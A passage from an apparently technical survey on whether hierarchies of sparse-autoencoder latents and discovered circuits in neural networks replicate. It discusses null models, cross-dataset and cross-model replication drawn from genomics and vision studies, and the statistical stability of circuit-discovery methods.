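5. The small matrix that describes a split low in the tree is a corner of the matrix that describes a higher split. Adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue, so the leading axis for a higher split carries at least as much variance as the one for a lower split.

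Nava and Wyart's example has seven words: "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, then "flower" and "tree" under plant and "bird" and "fish" under animal. For this tree they fitted the function $f(d) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$. Working out the eigenvalues from it gives:

| Eigenvalue | What the axis separates |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing (all seven words have the same sign) |
| 2.71 | plant, flower and tree from animal, bird and fish |
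| 1.80 | flower from tree |
| 1.80 | bird from fish |

The other three eigenvalues run from 1.73 down to 1.06. The two lower splits have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of their axes is equally valid. Nava and Wyart therefore compared subspaces when they tested real data, using the same overlap measure as for decoder vectors above. They sampled 15-word trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top word, and compared the predicted axes with the actual ones. For both word2vec and Gemma 2B's output vectors, the overlap was well above that with shuffled labels. The Gemma result held with and without whitening.

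They then applied Park and colleagues' test to vectors built entirely from the fitted function, again using 70% of the words for each concept. As in Gemma, the steps from parent to child were nearly perpendicular to the parent. Their baseline was a random parent, which Lee and colleagues consider a largely trivial baseline, but the main comparison doesn't depend on it. Vectors that contain only average co-occurrence give almost the same right angles as a language model, so the right angles are not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchy.

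The similar geometry in Gemma makes a common cause plausible, but the proof doesn't cover how a language model is trained. Nava and Wyart also left out words with several meanings, though a language model can use context to tell those meanings apart and a table of word counts can't. All the Gemma results concern its output vectors, so they don't show whether word counts can explain a tree of latents in a middle layer, where a latent might respond to sarcasm or to a bug in a program.

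### Is a tree inherited from text an artifact?

The tree shows that a trained network's vectors are organized by category, because it disappears when researchers shuffle the vectors among the words. But word counts produce the same tree, so it is no evidence that the network has a separate mechanism for representing hierarchies. Word2vec is also a trained model, but a very simple one that can only reflect which words occur together.

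Nava and Wyart go a little further and write that the organization "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". Their evidence supports the first half of that claim better than the second. A language model learns to predict text, and treating birds alike helps with that because birds occur in similar contexts. The same statistics could therefore create the tree and make it useful for prediction. Only interventions can show whether the network uses the tree. Sakata and colleagues' edits worked far better in some models than in others, which suggests that the answer varies by model.

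A tree's origin still matters for monitoring. Words that occur together are often related by topic rather than meaning. "Poison" and "antidote" share many contexts, for example, but a monitor for dangerous requests needs to tell them apart. A branch that merely reflects co-occurrence may group them together.

Cases where the taxonomy and the word counts disagree would be more informative than more cases where they agree. Whales are mammals, but texts about whales have a lot in common with texts about fish. If "whale" is closer to fish in the word counts but closer to mammals in the network, the network has learned something that the counts don't contain. A systematic test could match pairs of words by how often they co-occur, then check whether pairs from the same branch of the taxonomy are still closer in the network than pairs from different branches.

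### 141 hypotheses and a ladder of nulls

Kendiukhov (2026) used this kind of matching in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn*, a study of scGPT and Geneformer, two networks trained on gene activity in single cells. An AI agent proposed and tested 141 hypotheses about how the networks arrange their vectors for genes. Many concerned whether genes that regulate each other are close together or connected in some other characteristic way.

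The nulls became stricter. The weakest shuffled the vectors' coordinates among the genes. Another permuted the labels showing which genes regulate which. A stricter one linked each gene to its nearest neighbours, then rewired the links at random while keeping each gene's number of links the same. The coexpression-matched null permuted the regulation labels only among gene pairs with similar numbers of links and similar coexpression, which is how closely two genes' activity rises and falls together. The strictest audit required each result to beat whichever null was hardest for it.

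Several findings looked convincing until they met a harder test:

| Finding in scGPT | Easier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Gene vectors form loops | significant in at least 11 of 12 layers in every tissue (shuffled coordinates) | significant in 0 of 24 tests (rewired links) |
| Distance along the links between neighbours predicts regulation | accuracy score up by 0.017, significant in 3 of 3 tissues | up by 0.008, no longer significant in 2 of 3 (matched coexpression) |
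| A measure of curvature predicts regulation | up by 0.079 on average, positive in 24 of 24 tests (no null) | above the null in 0 of 6 data splits |

About 40 of the hypotheses gave results in the expected direction. Roughly 27 of these survived the main null chosen for them, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest audit. Effect size poorly predicted which results would survive. One of the study's largest effects, a gain of 0.112, beat its null in only one of six splits. When the agent added more biological annotations to its best predictor, the gain rose from 0.094 to 0.134, but the predictor no longer beat the null in any split.

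Even the surviving hypotheses need some caution, because with 141 tests at the 5% level, about seven would pass a single null by chance, and the agent chose new hypotheses based on earlier successes on the same tissues. The most robust finding was that within a community (a group of closely linked gene vectors), the genes that a regulator activates and the genes that it represses occupy distinguishable positions relative to the regulator, which helps predict regulation. The result was positive in all 22 tests and beat its null in every split. In the strictest audit, the remaining signal was mostly in immune tissue, and the average for lung tissue was slightly below the null.

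Kendiukhov tested whether the gene vectors have hyperbolic geometry, in which a tree fits naturally because space expands as quickly as the branches multiply. The vectors did not have this geometry, and Kendiukhov concluded that a tree is the wrong picture for these networks, even though their genes form communities. Agglomerative clustering of the same vectors would still have produced a dendrogram, or tree diagram.

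The real data had no more loop structure than one of the harder nulls, in which the links between genes were randomly rewired. Kendiukhov interprets this as a sign that the loops depend on exactly which genes are neighbours, but rewiring destroys that information and should then have reduced the loop structure. It seems more likely that the number of links per gene is enough to explain the loops, or that random rewiring creates loops of its own.

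Matching on coexpression has a different problem. Genes often rise and fall together because one regulates the other, so matching removes part of the effect being tested. Matching words by co-occurrence would do the same. A network that learned its categories from co-occurrence and relies on them in every prediction could still fail such a test. Failure would mean that the tree adds no information beyond the word counts, but the network could still be using the tree.

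## Does the hierarchy replicate on other data, in other models and by other methods?

A resample has the same biases as the dataset it comes from. Suppose a hospital freezes tumour samples immediately in one operating theatre and an hour later in another, and the delay changes the activity of several hundred genes. Clustering would then divide the tumours by theatre, and this division would have close to 100% support because nearly every bootstrap sample would show it. Comparing the clusters with a null model like M3C's wouldn't expose the problem either, because the samples really do fall into two groups. Another hospital's samples would not have this delay, which is why biologists ask for a second cohort (a separate group of patients).

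A tree of latents can be wrong in the same way. If most of the recipes in a corpus come from one website, latents for cooking and for that site's menu text will be active in the same documents. Every resample of the documents and every training run on that corpus with a new seed will then put them on the same branch.

### The in-group proportion

Kapp and Tibshirani, in *Reproducibility of Gene Expression Clusters*, describe a way to look for the clusters of one dataset in another:

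1. Take the centre of each cluster in the first dataset, which is the average profile of its tumours.
2. Correlate each tumour in the second dataset with every centre, and assign it to the cluster whose centre correlates best.
3. Find each new tumour's nearest neighbour, the other new tumour whose profile correlates with it most strongly.
4. For each cluster, compute the share of its new tumours whose nearest neighbour was assigned to the same cluster.

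The result is the in-group proportion (IGP). If $c(i)$ is the cluster assigned to tumour $i$ and $n(i)$ is its nearest neighbour, then

$$\mathrm{IGP}(u) = \frac{\#\{i : c(i) = u \text{ and } c(n(i)) = u\}}{\#\{i : c(i) = u\}} .$$

If 40 new tumours go to a cluster and 34 of them have their nearest neighbour there too, its IGP is 0.85.

Step 2 assigns every tumour to a cluster even if the new data contain nothing like the original clusters, so steps 3 and 4 check whether the clusters replicate. But a large cluster can get a high IGP by chance. If 80 of 100 tumours go to one cluster, a neighbour picked at random would be in it 80% of the time. Kapp and Tibshirani therefore compare the IGP with a null distribution. They describe the cluster centres by their positions along the principal components, shuffle these positions among the centres, and repeat the classification with the shuffled centres.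 The p-value is the share of shuffled runs that give an IGP at least as high. Each cluster gets its own p-value, so a researcher can keep some clusters and reject others.

A low p-value shows that the old centres divide the new data better than scrambled ones do, but not that there are gaps between the groups. Even in a dense, continuous cloud, most points are on the same side of any dividing line as their nearest neighbour. A pattern can therefore reappear in new data that has no clusters, as with the artificial glioblastoma data.

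### Breast cancer subtypes

Early clustering studies divided breast tumours into five subtypes: luminal A, luminal B, basal-like, ERBB2-positive and normal-like. In *Discovery and validation of breast cancer subtypes*, Kapp, Jeffrey and colleagues (2006) could consistently identify only three groups in 599 microarrays from five datasets: tumours with high activity of the growth gene ERBB2, and the remaining tumours split into two groups by whether the oestrogen receptor gene was active. The broad divisions replicated better than finer ones, such as the one between luminal A and luminal B.

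*Breast cancer molecular profiling with single sample predictors* (Weigelt, Mackay and colleagues, 2010) later compared, on the same patients, three classifiers that assign a new tumour to one of the five subtypes. Each classifier produced subtypes with similar differences in survival, but the three often put the same patient in different subtypes. Only the basal-like group was consistent. The average behaviour of groups can therefore replicate while the membership of individual items remains uncertain. If a monitor watches a family of latents, the family's membership determines which latents it watches.

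### Matching cell types across laboratories

Many laboratories cluster single cells by gene activity to find new cell types. Each laboratory chooses its own settings and names, so nobody can tell from the labels whether two laboratories have found the same type. Crow, Paul and colleagues (2018) introduced MetaNeighbor, a method for checking this, in *Characterizing the replicability of cell types defined by single cell RNA-sequencing data*.

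They first correlate the gene activity of every pair of cells, using genes that vary a lot, and rescale the ranked correlations to run from 0 to 1. Then they hide the labels of one dataset and let the labelled cells vote. For a cell $i$ with hidden label and a type $T$ from the other datasets, the score is

$$s_T(i) = \frac{\sum_{j \in T} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j} w_{ij}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of cells $i$ and $j$. The denominator corrects for cells that resemble everything. Finally, they reveal the labels and compute the AUROC, the probability that a cell of the matching type scores higher than a cell of another type. Guessing gives 0.5. Both cells in this comparison come from the hidden dataset, so a bias that shifts all of one laboratory's cells equally has little effect.

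Crow and colleagues applied this to three studies of interneurons, a class of brain cells, with 45 subtypes in total. They counted two subtypes as a match if each was the other's best match or if the AUROC was at least 0.95. This gave 11 replicated subtypes, which covered 24 of the 45 labels. One study had defined its six subtypes by marker genes, ancestry and position in the brain, without clustering, and all six had a match. Of the 39 subtypes that came from clustering, only 18 had a match.

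Some of the other 21 may still belong to a real group. One study treated interneurons marked by the protein parvalbumin as a single type, while another split them into several subtypes, nearly all of which scored above 0.9 for the single type. The parent type therefore replicated, although the two studies divided it at different levels of detail. Crow and colleagues recommend testing broad categories before subtle ones, which would also suit a tree of latents.

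An AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing what the type was compared with. Randomly chosen sets of genes averaged 0.80 at telling neurons from other brain cells. *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass* describes a stricter test, which compares the best-matching type only with the second best. Crow and colleagues also call their estimates optimistic, because most of the types were originally defined from gene activity.

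The method can handle as many groups as a tree of latents is likely to have. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* reports running it on 8.3 million cells in 10,352 clusters.

### Testing a frozen tree of latents

To test a tree on new text, a researcher keeps the SAE, the branches and every threshold fixed and runs the text through the network. For each latent in a branch, she finds the latent it is most often active with on the new text and checks whether that latent is in the same branch. The fraction of the branch's latents that pass this check is the in-group proportion, applied to latents instead of tumours.

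Testing whether a hierarchy replicates on a second corpus with the same SAE requires comparing feature activations. The decoder vectors don't change with the text, so a dendrogram built from them would be identical on any corpus, and the match would not be evidence of replication. Testing that kind of dendrogram requires training a new SAE on the second corpus.

Another model has different latents, so MetaNeighbor is the better template here. Latents correspond to cells, documents to genes, models to laboratories, and branches to cell types. The researcher runs the same documents through both models and records how active each latent is on each document. She then hides the branch labels in the second model and predicts them from the first model. Whole documents are safer than tokens because models split text into tokens differently.

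A quick way to check whether a hierarchy replicates across models is to pool their latents into one tree. In *Cross-species transcriptomic atlas of dorsal root ganglia reveals species-specific programs*, a dendrogram of cells from mice, guinea pigs, monkeys and humans grouped them by cell type rather than species. If the tree of latents splits by model before it splits by concept, most of its structure is specific to the models.

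What a failure means depends on what the researcher changed:

| What changed | Likely meaning if the branch disappears |
|---|---|
| Sample of the same kind of text | artifact of the first sample |
| Kind of text | the branch describes the first corpus, if its latents are active often enough on the new text to tell |
| Method, on the same network | artifact of the first method, unless the second is known to miss such groups |
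| Layer | the branch is specific to the first layer |
| Checkpoint (a copy of the network saved at another point in training) | training created or dissolved the branch, if the SAE still reconstructs the activations well |
| Model | the branch is specific to the first model, if it passed the tests on that model |

The tests on the original model should come first, because an artifact and a model-specific branch both disappear in another model. Dorrell's link between stray spaces and beaches is an example of the second row. It held only on computer code, so a researcher with only code to test on would have had no reason to doubt it.

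A branch that exists in only one model can still be useful for monitoring that model. But a claim about how language models in general organize concepts requires the branch to exist in many models.

No one appears to have published a test of this kind for a tree of latents in a language model. The nearest evidence comes from vision models.

### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, showed 162 models the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they computed how similarly it represents every pair of photographs and broke this table of similarities down into 50 dimensions. Each dimension is a list of non-negative numbers, one per photograph, which might be high for all pictures of food and close to zero for the rest. Because every model saw the same photographs,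 the dimensions can be compared directly across models.

The universality of a dimension measures how well it reappears in other models. Mahner and colleagues paired the dimensions of two models one-to-one, took the squared cosine of each pair, and corrected it for the agreement that remains when the photographs are shuffled. They averaged each dimension's corrected scores over the other 161 models. A score of 1 means the dimension is the same in all of them, and 0 means it matches no better than chance.

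Scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the breakdown on a single model with new starting values gave a median agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were less consistent between models than a typical one was within its own. The controls were:

| Dimensions from | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | trained models | 0.030 |
| Image pixels | trained models | 0.031 |
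| Untrained networks | trained models | 0.047 |
| Trained models | other trained models | 0.196 |
| Untrained networks | other untrained networks | 0.223 |

Noise scores slightly above zero because the correction sets negative scores to zero and keeps the lucky positive ones.

Untrained networks agreed with one another at least as well as trained ones did. Agreement between models is therefore not evidence of learning by itself, since the photographs and the architectures can produce it. The evidence of learning is the 0.047, which shows that trained models share something that untrained networks lack. To test whether learning produced a tree found in ten language models, a study would also need to build trees from ten untrained ones and compare them with each other and with the trained models' trees.

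Mahner and colleagues asked people to label about a thousand of the dimensions after looking at the photographs that scored highest on each. People could not name a pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal, 80% had a theme that was at least partly about meaning, such as animals or food. The most universal tenth also followed object categories closely, with about 78% of their variance lying between categories, whereas about 71% of the variance in the least universal tenth lay within categories.

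Still, the less universal dimensions seem to be real properties of one model that others lack, not just noise. Removing one damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarities about as much as removing a universal one (the correlation between universality and importance was only 0.08 in the typical model). It is unknown whether these dimensions would survive retraining the same model from another seed, because the 0.84 comes from repeating only the breakdown, not the training.

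The team also repeated the analysis with a second set of photographs, which showed objects in cluttered scenes. The ranking of the models by average universality stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.81. This is a weaker result than replicating the dimensions themselves, because a model can keep its place in the ranking while its dimensions change.

Many of the models had similar training, which may explain part of what they share. The team compared 25 networks with the same architecture and training images but different tasks, such as removing noise, estimating depth or classifying objects. Their universality was low, averaging 0.05 to 0.12 depending on the group of tasks, and was highest for tasks that involve recognizing objects or scenes. By contrast, architecture had no significant effect among 64 models trained to classify the same image collection. A property found in models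 with very different designs may therefore still depend on a shared task.

Comparing networks with people or animals avoids some of these shared causes. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out ($r = 0.76$), and at predicting the activity of neurons in a visual area of the macaque brain ($r = 0.74$). Among untrained networks, the correlation between universality and accuracy was still 0.67 for human choices, although their predictions were barely better than chance, but only 0.06 for macaque neurons. The results from untrained networks therefore make the neurons the more convincing benchmark.

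These results don't test a hierarchy, because the dimensions have no parents or children. Mahner and colleagues also note that their method can't recover features that encode a concept at several levels of abstraction. Their results suggest that many categories replicate across models, but don't show whether the arrangement of those categories does.

### Latents against a known taxonomy

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did look at levels, but only in DINOv2, a vision model that learned from images without labels. They trained a separate SAE of 12,288 latents on each of its 40 layers. The images came from ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are entries in WordNet, so the researchers didn't have to build a tree themselves.

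For each latent they listed the classes on which it is active, $C$, and found the smallest WordNet category $h$ that contains them all. The latent's score is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|},$$

where $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes in that category. (This differs from activation coverage, which compares two latents.) One latent in layer 24 was active on seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, since ImageNet has 59 classes of bird. A latent active on every bird and nothing else would score 1.

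In layer 24, most latents responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. By layer 36, there were 90 latents that each perfectly covered a category of several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. The same test in an early layer would have found almost nothing, because the vector that summarizes the image carries little information there. That failure wouldn't count against the result in layer 36.

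The 90 latents are under 1% of the dictionary, and there was no control to show how many to expect without a hierarchy. Random sets of classes would be a weak control because they would almost never cover a whole category. Members of a small category also tend to look alike. Grey whales and killer whales are both large dark shapes in the sea, so a latent for that appearance would get perfect coverage of "whale" without representing what a whale is. Running the same SAEs on an untrained copy of DINOv2, or on simple image statistics, would show how much of the result appearance could explain. Testing categories whose members look different, such as musical instruments as a whole, would also help show this.

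The comparison also treats each latent separately. It shows that some latents match broad categories and others match narrow ones, but not that a "whale" latent and a "killer whale" latent are related. Replicating the tree would require checking those links as well, with another seed and another model.

### When two methods agree

Researchers often support a grouping by showing that a second method finds it too. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) measured how often this happens with ordinary tables of data in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* The tables included iris measurements, word counts of famous authors and gene activity in tumours. They repeatedly took a random part of each table, grouped the rows by several methods, and compared the groupings using the adjusted Rand index, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

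Most pairs of methods scored around 0.5, except k-means and k-means++, which scored 0.812. These are the same algorithm except that k-means++ chooses its starting centres more carefully, so their agreement mostly reflects the algorithm rather than the data. Single linkage agreed least with the others and was the least consistent from one part of a table to another. But it was the least likely to find false clusters in the tests by Tokuda and colleagues described earlier, so a method that disagrees with the rest is not necessarily wrong.

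Stable groups could also be wrong. Gan and colleagues reduced data from a set of breast tumours to a few dimensions. The resulting groups were moderately consistent across random subsets of the data but were unrelated to the known classes.

The results cover only tabular data, so the 0.5 figure may not hold for latents. Gan and colleagues also used the best-performing distance measure for each kind of hierarchical clustering on each dataset, and the best measure varied widely. With latents, there is usually no known answer to guide that choice.

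Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence that a branch is real if shared assumptions lead them to make the same mistakes. Suppose a method reports 80% of real branches and 20% of false ones. A report from it then multiplies the odds that a branch is real by 4. If a second method is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, agreement between the two multiplies the odds by $0.64/0.04 = 16$. But suppose the methods tend to make the same mistakes, so that 70% of real branches and 15% of false ones appear in both methods' reports. Agreement then multiplies the odds by only 4.7, little more than a report from one method alone.

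Most ways of building a tree of latents are close to this second case. Average linkage and Ward's method, applied to the same decoder vectors, share the SAE and the text it was trained on. Clustering by co-activation uses activations instead of decoder vectors, but they come from the same SAE. Vectors computed from labelled words, like those of Park and colleagues, don't require an SAE, so their agreement with a tree of latents is more informative. Even then, word co-occurrence in the training text could produce the same branch in both.

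Researchers can estimate how much of the agreement between two methods comes from the methods themselves by running both on null data, such as shuffled activations. If the two trees have an agreement score of 0.6 on real activations and 0.1 on shuffled ones, most of the agreement comes from the activations. If the score on shuffled activations is 0.55, almost all of it comes from the methods.

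## Are circuits stable enough to be grouped into families?

Researchers compare whole circuits as well as latents. If the circuits for two tasks share most of their parts, the tasks may belong to one family. Researchers can apply hierarchical clustering to a table of these overlaps. But each circuit is an estimate that can change with a new sample of prompts or a different setting.

### How researchers find a circuit

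A circuit search treats the network as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), and an edge means that one component's output is part of another's input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges by this definition.

The search also needs a task and pairs of prompts. In indirect object identification, a clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt has different names and no longer points to Mary. The researcher runs the network on the clean prompt but gives one edge the activation it would carry on the corrupted prompt. The edge's effect is the resulting change in the output:

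$$S(e,x,x') = Y\big(x, M_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x, M_e(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the clean prompt, $x'$ the corrupted one, and $M_e(x)$ the activation that edge $e$ carries on $x$. $Y$ measures the output, for example by the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If this difference is 3.0 before the swap and 1.8 after it, the edge's effect is −1.2.

The effect varies between prompts, so the researcher averages it over $n$ pairs,

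$$\hat S(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(e,x_i,x'_i),$$

and keeps the edges with the largest averages, ignoring the sign. Sampling enters through the choice of the $n$ pairs. The threshold then turns small differences into all-or-nothing ones. If a circuit has 20 edges, the 20th and 21st may have almost the same average, yet only one of them gets in.

Measuring the effect of every edge exactly takes two runs of the network per edge for each prompt pair, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 Small with 1,000 pairs. Most searches therefore use gradients to estimate the effects. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient of the output, which assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

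### One task, many circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the result varies. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and "greater-than", in which the model has to complete a year with a later one.

In GPT-2 Small, the exact effect of an edge typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaged over 100 prompts, an edge's score would therefore have a standard error of about 5% of its value if computed exactly, and 10% or more with EAP. Edges whose true averages differ by less than that can easily swap places in the ranking.

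Next, they used EAP-IG to find circuits from 100 bootstrap datasets for each model and task, from newly generated datasets, and from paraphrased prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index of their edges. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The paraphrasing test left out subject-verb agreement, so the third column averages only the five combinations of model and task that have results for all three kinds of change:

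| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Same five combinations | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| New dataset | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges.

Oddly, resampling old prompts changes the circuit more than writing new ones. A bootstrap sample contains fewer distinct prompts than a fresh dataset of the same size, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. For Llama 3.2 1B on the indirect object task, circuit error was 0.66 in the bootstrap runs and 0.15 with new datasets, which suggests that the two experiments differed in more than the sampling.

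The bootstrap figures behind the mean of 0.56 also vary widely, from 0.33 for greater-than in the instruction-tuned Llama to 1.00 for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The perfect score is less impressive because that circuit has only one edge with the default settings. Without that circuit, the mean falls to 0.50.

Changing the method could have a larger effect than changing the data. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two variants of EAP-IG found circuits for the greater-than task with 10 and 28 edges. They shared three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. On the indirect-object task, two methods found circuits with six and nine edges that shared one (0.071). Circuit error was nearly the same for both circuits in each pair, so it could not be used to tell which was better. Subject-verb agreement was less sensitive to the method, with a Jaccard index above 0.5 for every variant.

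Méloux and colleagues tested only three simple tasks and one family of methods. They argue that other methods would have similar problems, since nearly all of them average noisy scores and then apply a cutoff. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, which could hide a stable core. There was some sign of such a core when the team varied many settings at once for the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the 330 circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

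Circuits looked less stable in a larger test of settings. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04, meaning almost no overlap. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones, so two analysts could give opposite accounts of where the model does the task.

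Part of this disagreement comes from differences in circuit size. The index for two circuits can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. A third of Mahale's circuits had 10 edges and over a third had 5,000 or more, so nearly a quarter of all pairs could not have scored above 0.002. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the two circuits had different dominant layers in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random sets of edges. The circuits therefore carry some information about the network, but the choice of settings still matters.

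### Noise or several right answers?

Circuits may vary because there is too little data, in which case more prompts will help. They may also vary because several circuits fit the behaviour equally well even with unlimited data (non-identifiability).

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated non-identifiability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are only four possible inputs, so sampling noise didn't affect the results. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several interpretations that all fitted its activations.

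In larger networks, at least some of the variation is noise. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) repeatedly searched for circuits in CLIP, a model that links images with text, using 8 to 128 images at a time. The overlap between runs rose steadily with the number of images. Better scoring can also make circuits more stable. EAP-IG gives equal weight to each gradient between the corrupted and the clean prompt. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. When new prompts were drawn, the resulting circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and often more stable.

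However, this improvement did not remove differences between sentence templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits for single prompts overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. What people regard as one task may therefore involve two mechanisms, and averaging over both would hide the difference between them. Each template may still have a definite circuit, so this variation is neither noise nor non-identifiability.

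Adding more prompts from a single template can help separate these explanations. If the overlap between independent searches then approaches 1, most of the variation was noise. If it levels off lower, several circuits may fit equally well. Several circuits may also fit equally well when overlap is high, because a search can return the same one every time, just as k-means can keep returning the same grouping.

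### The distance between two circuits needs a yardstick

Suppose the circuits for two tasks have a Jaccard index of 0.50, which gives a clustering distance of 1 − 0.50 = 0.50. If two estimates of the same task's circuit have an index of 0.56, they are already 0.44 apart. The distance between the tasks is only 0.06 larger, and single comparisons vary by more than that. For indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, one of the steadier cases, the index had a standard deviation of about 0.13 across pairs of bootstrap circuits. With one circuit per task, a researcher therefore can't tell these two tasks apart. A dendrogram would still join them at height 0.50, without showing that two estimates of either task's circuit would join at 0.44.

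The baseline has to come from the same kind of data as the comparison. If each circuit comes from a fresh dataset, the relevant baseline is closer to 0.79 than 0.56, and an index of 0.50 between tasks would be clearly below it.

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, carried out a comparison with such a yardstick. Their task was to copy a word from earlier in a sequence, using words from one of four frequency bands or a mixture of all four. For each of these five conditions, they drew three sets of words and searched for a circuit in each set, using a method that removes edges one at a time if the output barely changes. They did this in five Pythia models:

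| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 |

The middle column shows that, for the largest model, almost all of the difference between rare and common words is ordinary variation between searches. Without that column, the 0.366 would suggest that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. The small gap that remains after accounting for this variation is statistically significant in every model, so a tree might still separate the bands with enough repeats.

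Even then, we would learn little from the branches about how the model works. Makou and colleagues added the edges found in only one condition to the core that all conditions shared. These edges improved accuracy in the other conditions 81–97% as much as in their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges found in most conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. As a check, the team trained small networks to use two different rules, and the same analysis detected the difference.

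Greater overlap doesn't guarantee that circuits are interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of a task in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct must keep track of which items belong together. Two variants' circuits had an overlap index of 0.46, higher than the 0.366 for Makou and colleagues' interchangeable circuits. But one variant's circuit recovered only 39% of the model's behaviour on the other variant, while that variant's own circuit recovered 93%. The shortfall was about ten times what bootstrap noise would explain. The two studies used different models and searches, so their indices aren't strictly comparable. Still, circuits should be grouped into families by whether they can replace one another as well as by the edges they share.

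A tree of tasks should therefore include several circuits per task, each found on a separate sample of prompts and given its own leaf. The tree can distinguish the tasks only if circuits from the same task merge with each other before they join those of other tasks. The researcher can test this by shuffling the task labels among the leaves. All circuits should have a similar number of edges, because otherwise the limit on the index will make the tree group them by size.

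### A dendrogram with a circuit for every prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) built a tree much like this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They traced a separate circuit for each prompt from a single run of the model, without averaging. Each edge in a circuit records the direction in activation space that carries the information. They then clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance with average linkage.

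For indirect objects in GPT-2 Small, the tree had two main branches, depending on which of the two names came first in the second clause. In Pythia 160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording of the prompt. The clustering did not use the template labels, so its agreement with them is good evidence that the groups are not arbitrary. But the main division differs between the two models, so it doesn't describe how language models in general solve the task.

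In a multilingual model, the circuits divided first by template and then by language. The average distance between two languages' circuits correlated at 0.88 with how distantly the languages are related. This evidence is weaker than the high correlation suggests, because it rests on six pairs made from only four languages. Four language labels can be shuffled in only 24 ways, so a permutation test could not give a p-value below 0.042. The correlation was similar in Gemma 2 2B (0.84), but that test used the same four languages. Franco and colleagues describe the language result as suggestive. They compare the tree of circuits with known categories but report no support values for its branches in the main text. Resampling prompts within each template would be an easy way to add them.

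### What Certified Circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee against small changes to the dataset. Their procedure works with any search whose result doesn't depend on the order of the examples:

1. Delete each example with probability $p$ and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component (an edge or a neuron) is in the circuit.
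3. Certify a component as "in" if the evidence shows that it appears with a probability above a threshold $\tau$, and as "out" if it is absent with a probability above $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain and leave it out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the certified decisions then hold if someone adds, removes or replaces up to

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

examples. To see why, suppose $r$ examples change. With probability $p^r$, the random deletion removes all of them, and the search gets the same data as before. A component's probability of appearing can therefore fall by at most $1-p^r$. If it starts above $\tau$, it stays above one half as long as $p^r \ge 1.5-\tau$, and solving for $r$ gives the formula.

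For images, the team used $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, which gives $r=1$. Changing one image could then lower a component's probability from 0.95 to 0.55. A majority of runs would still include the component, but it would no longer pass the threshold, so it could lose its certificate and drop out of the circuit. The theorem states that the certified decision stays the same, but the proof only establishes that the majority does, which only rules out a switch from "in" to "out".

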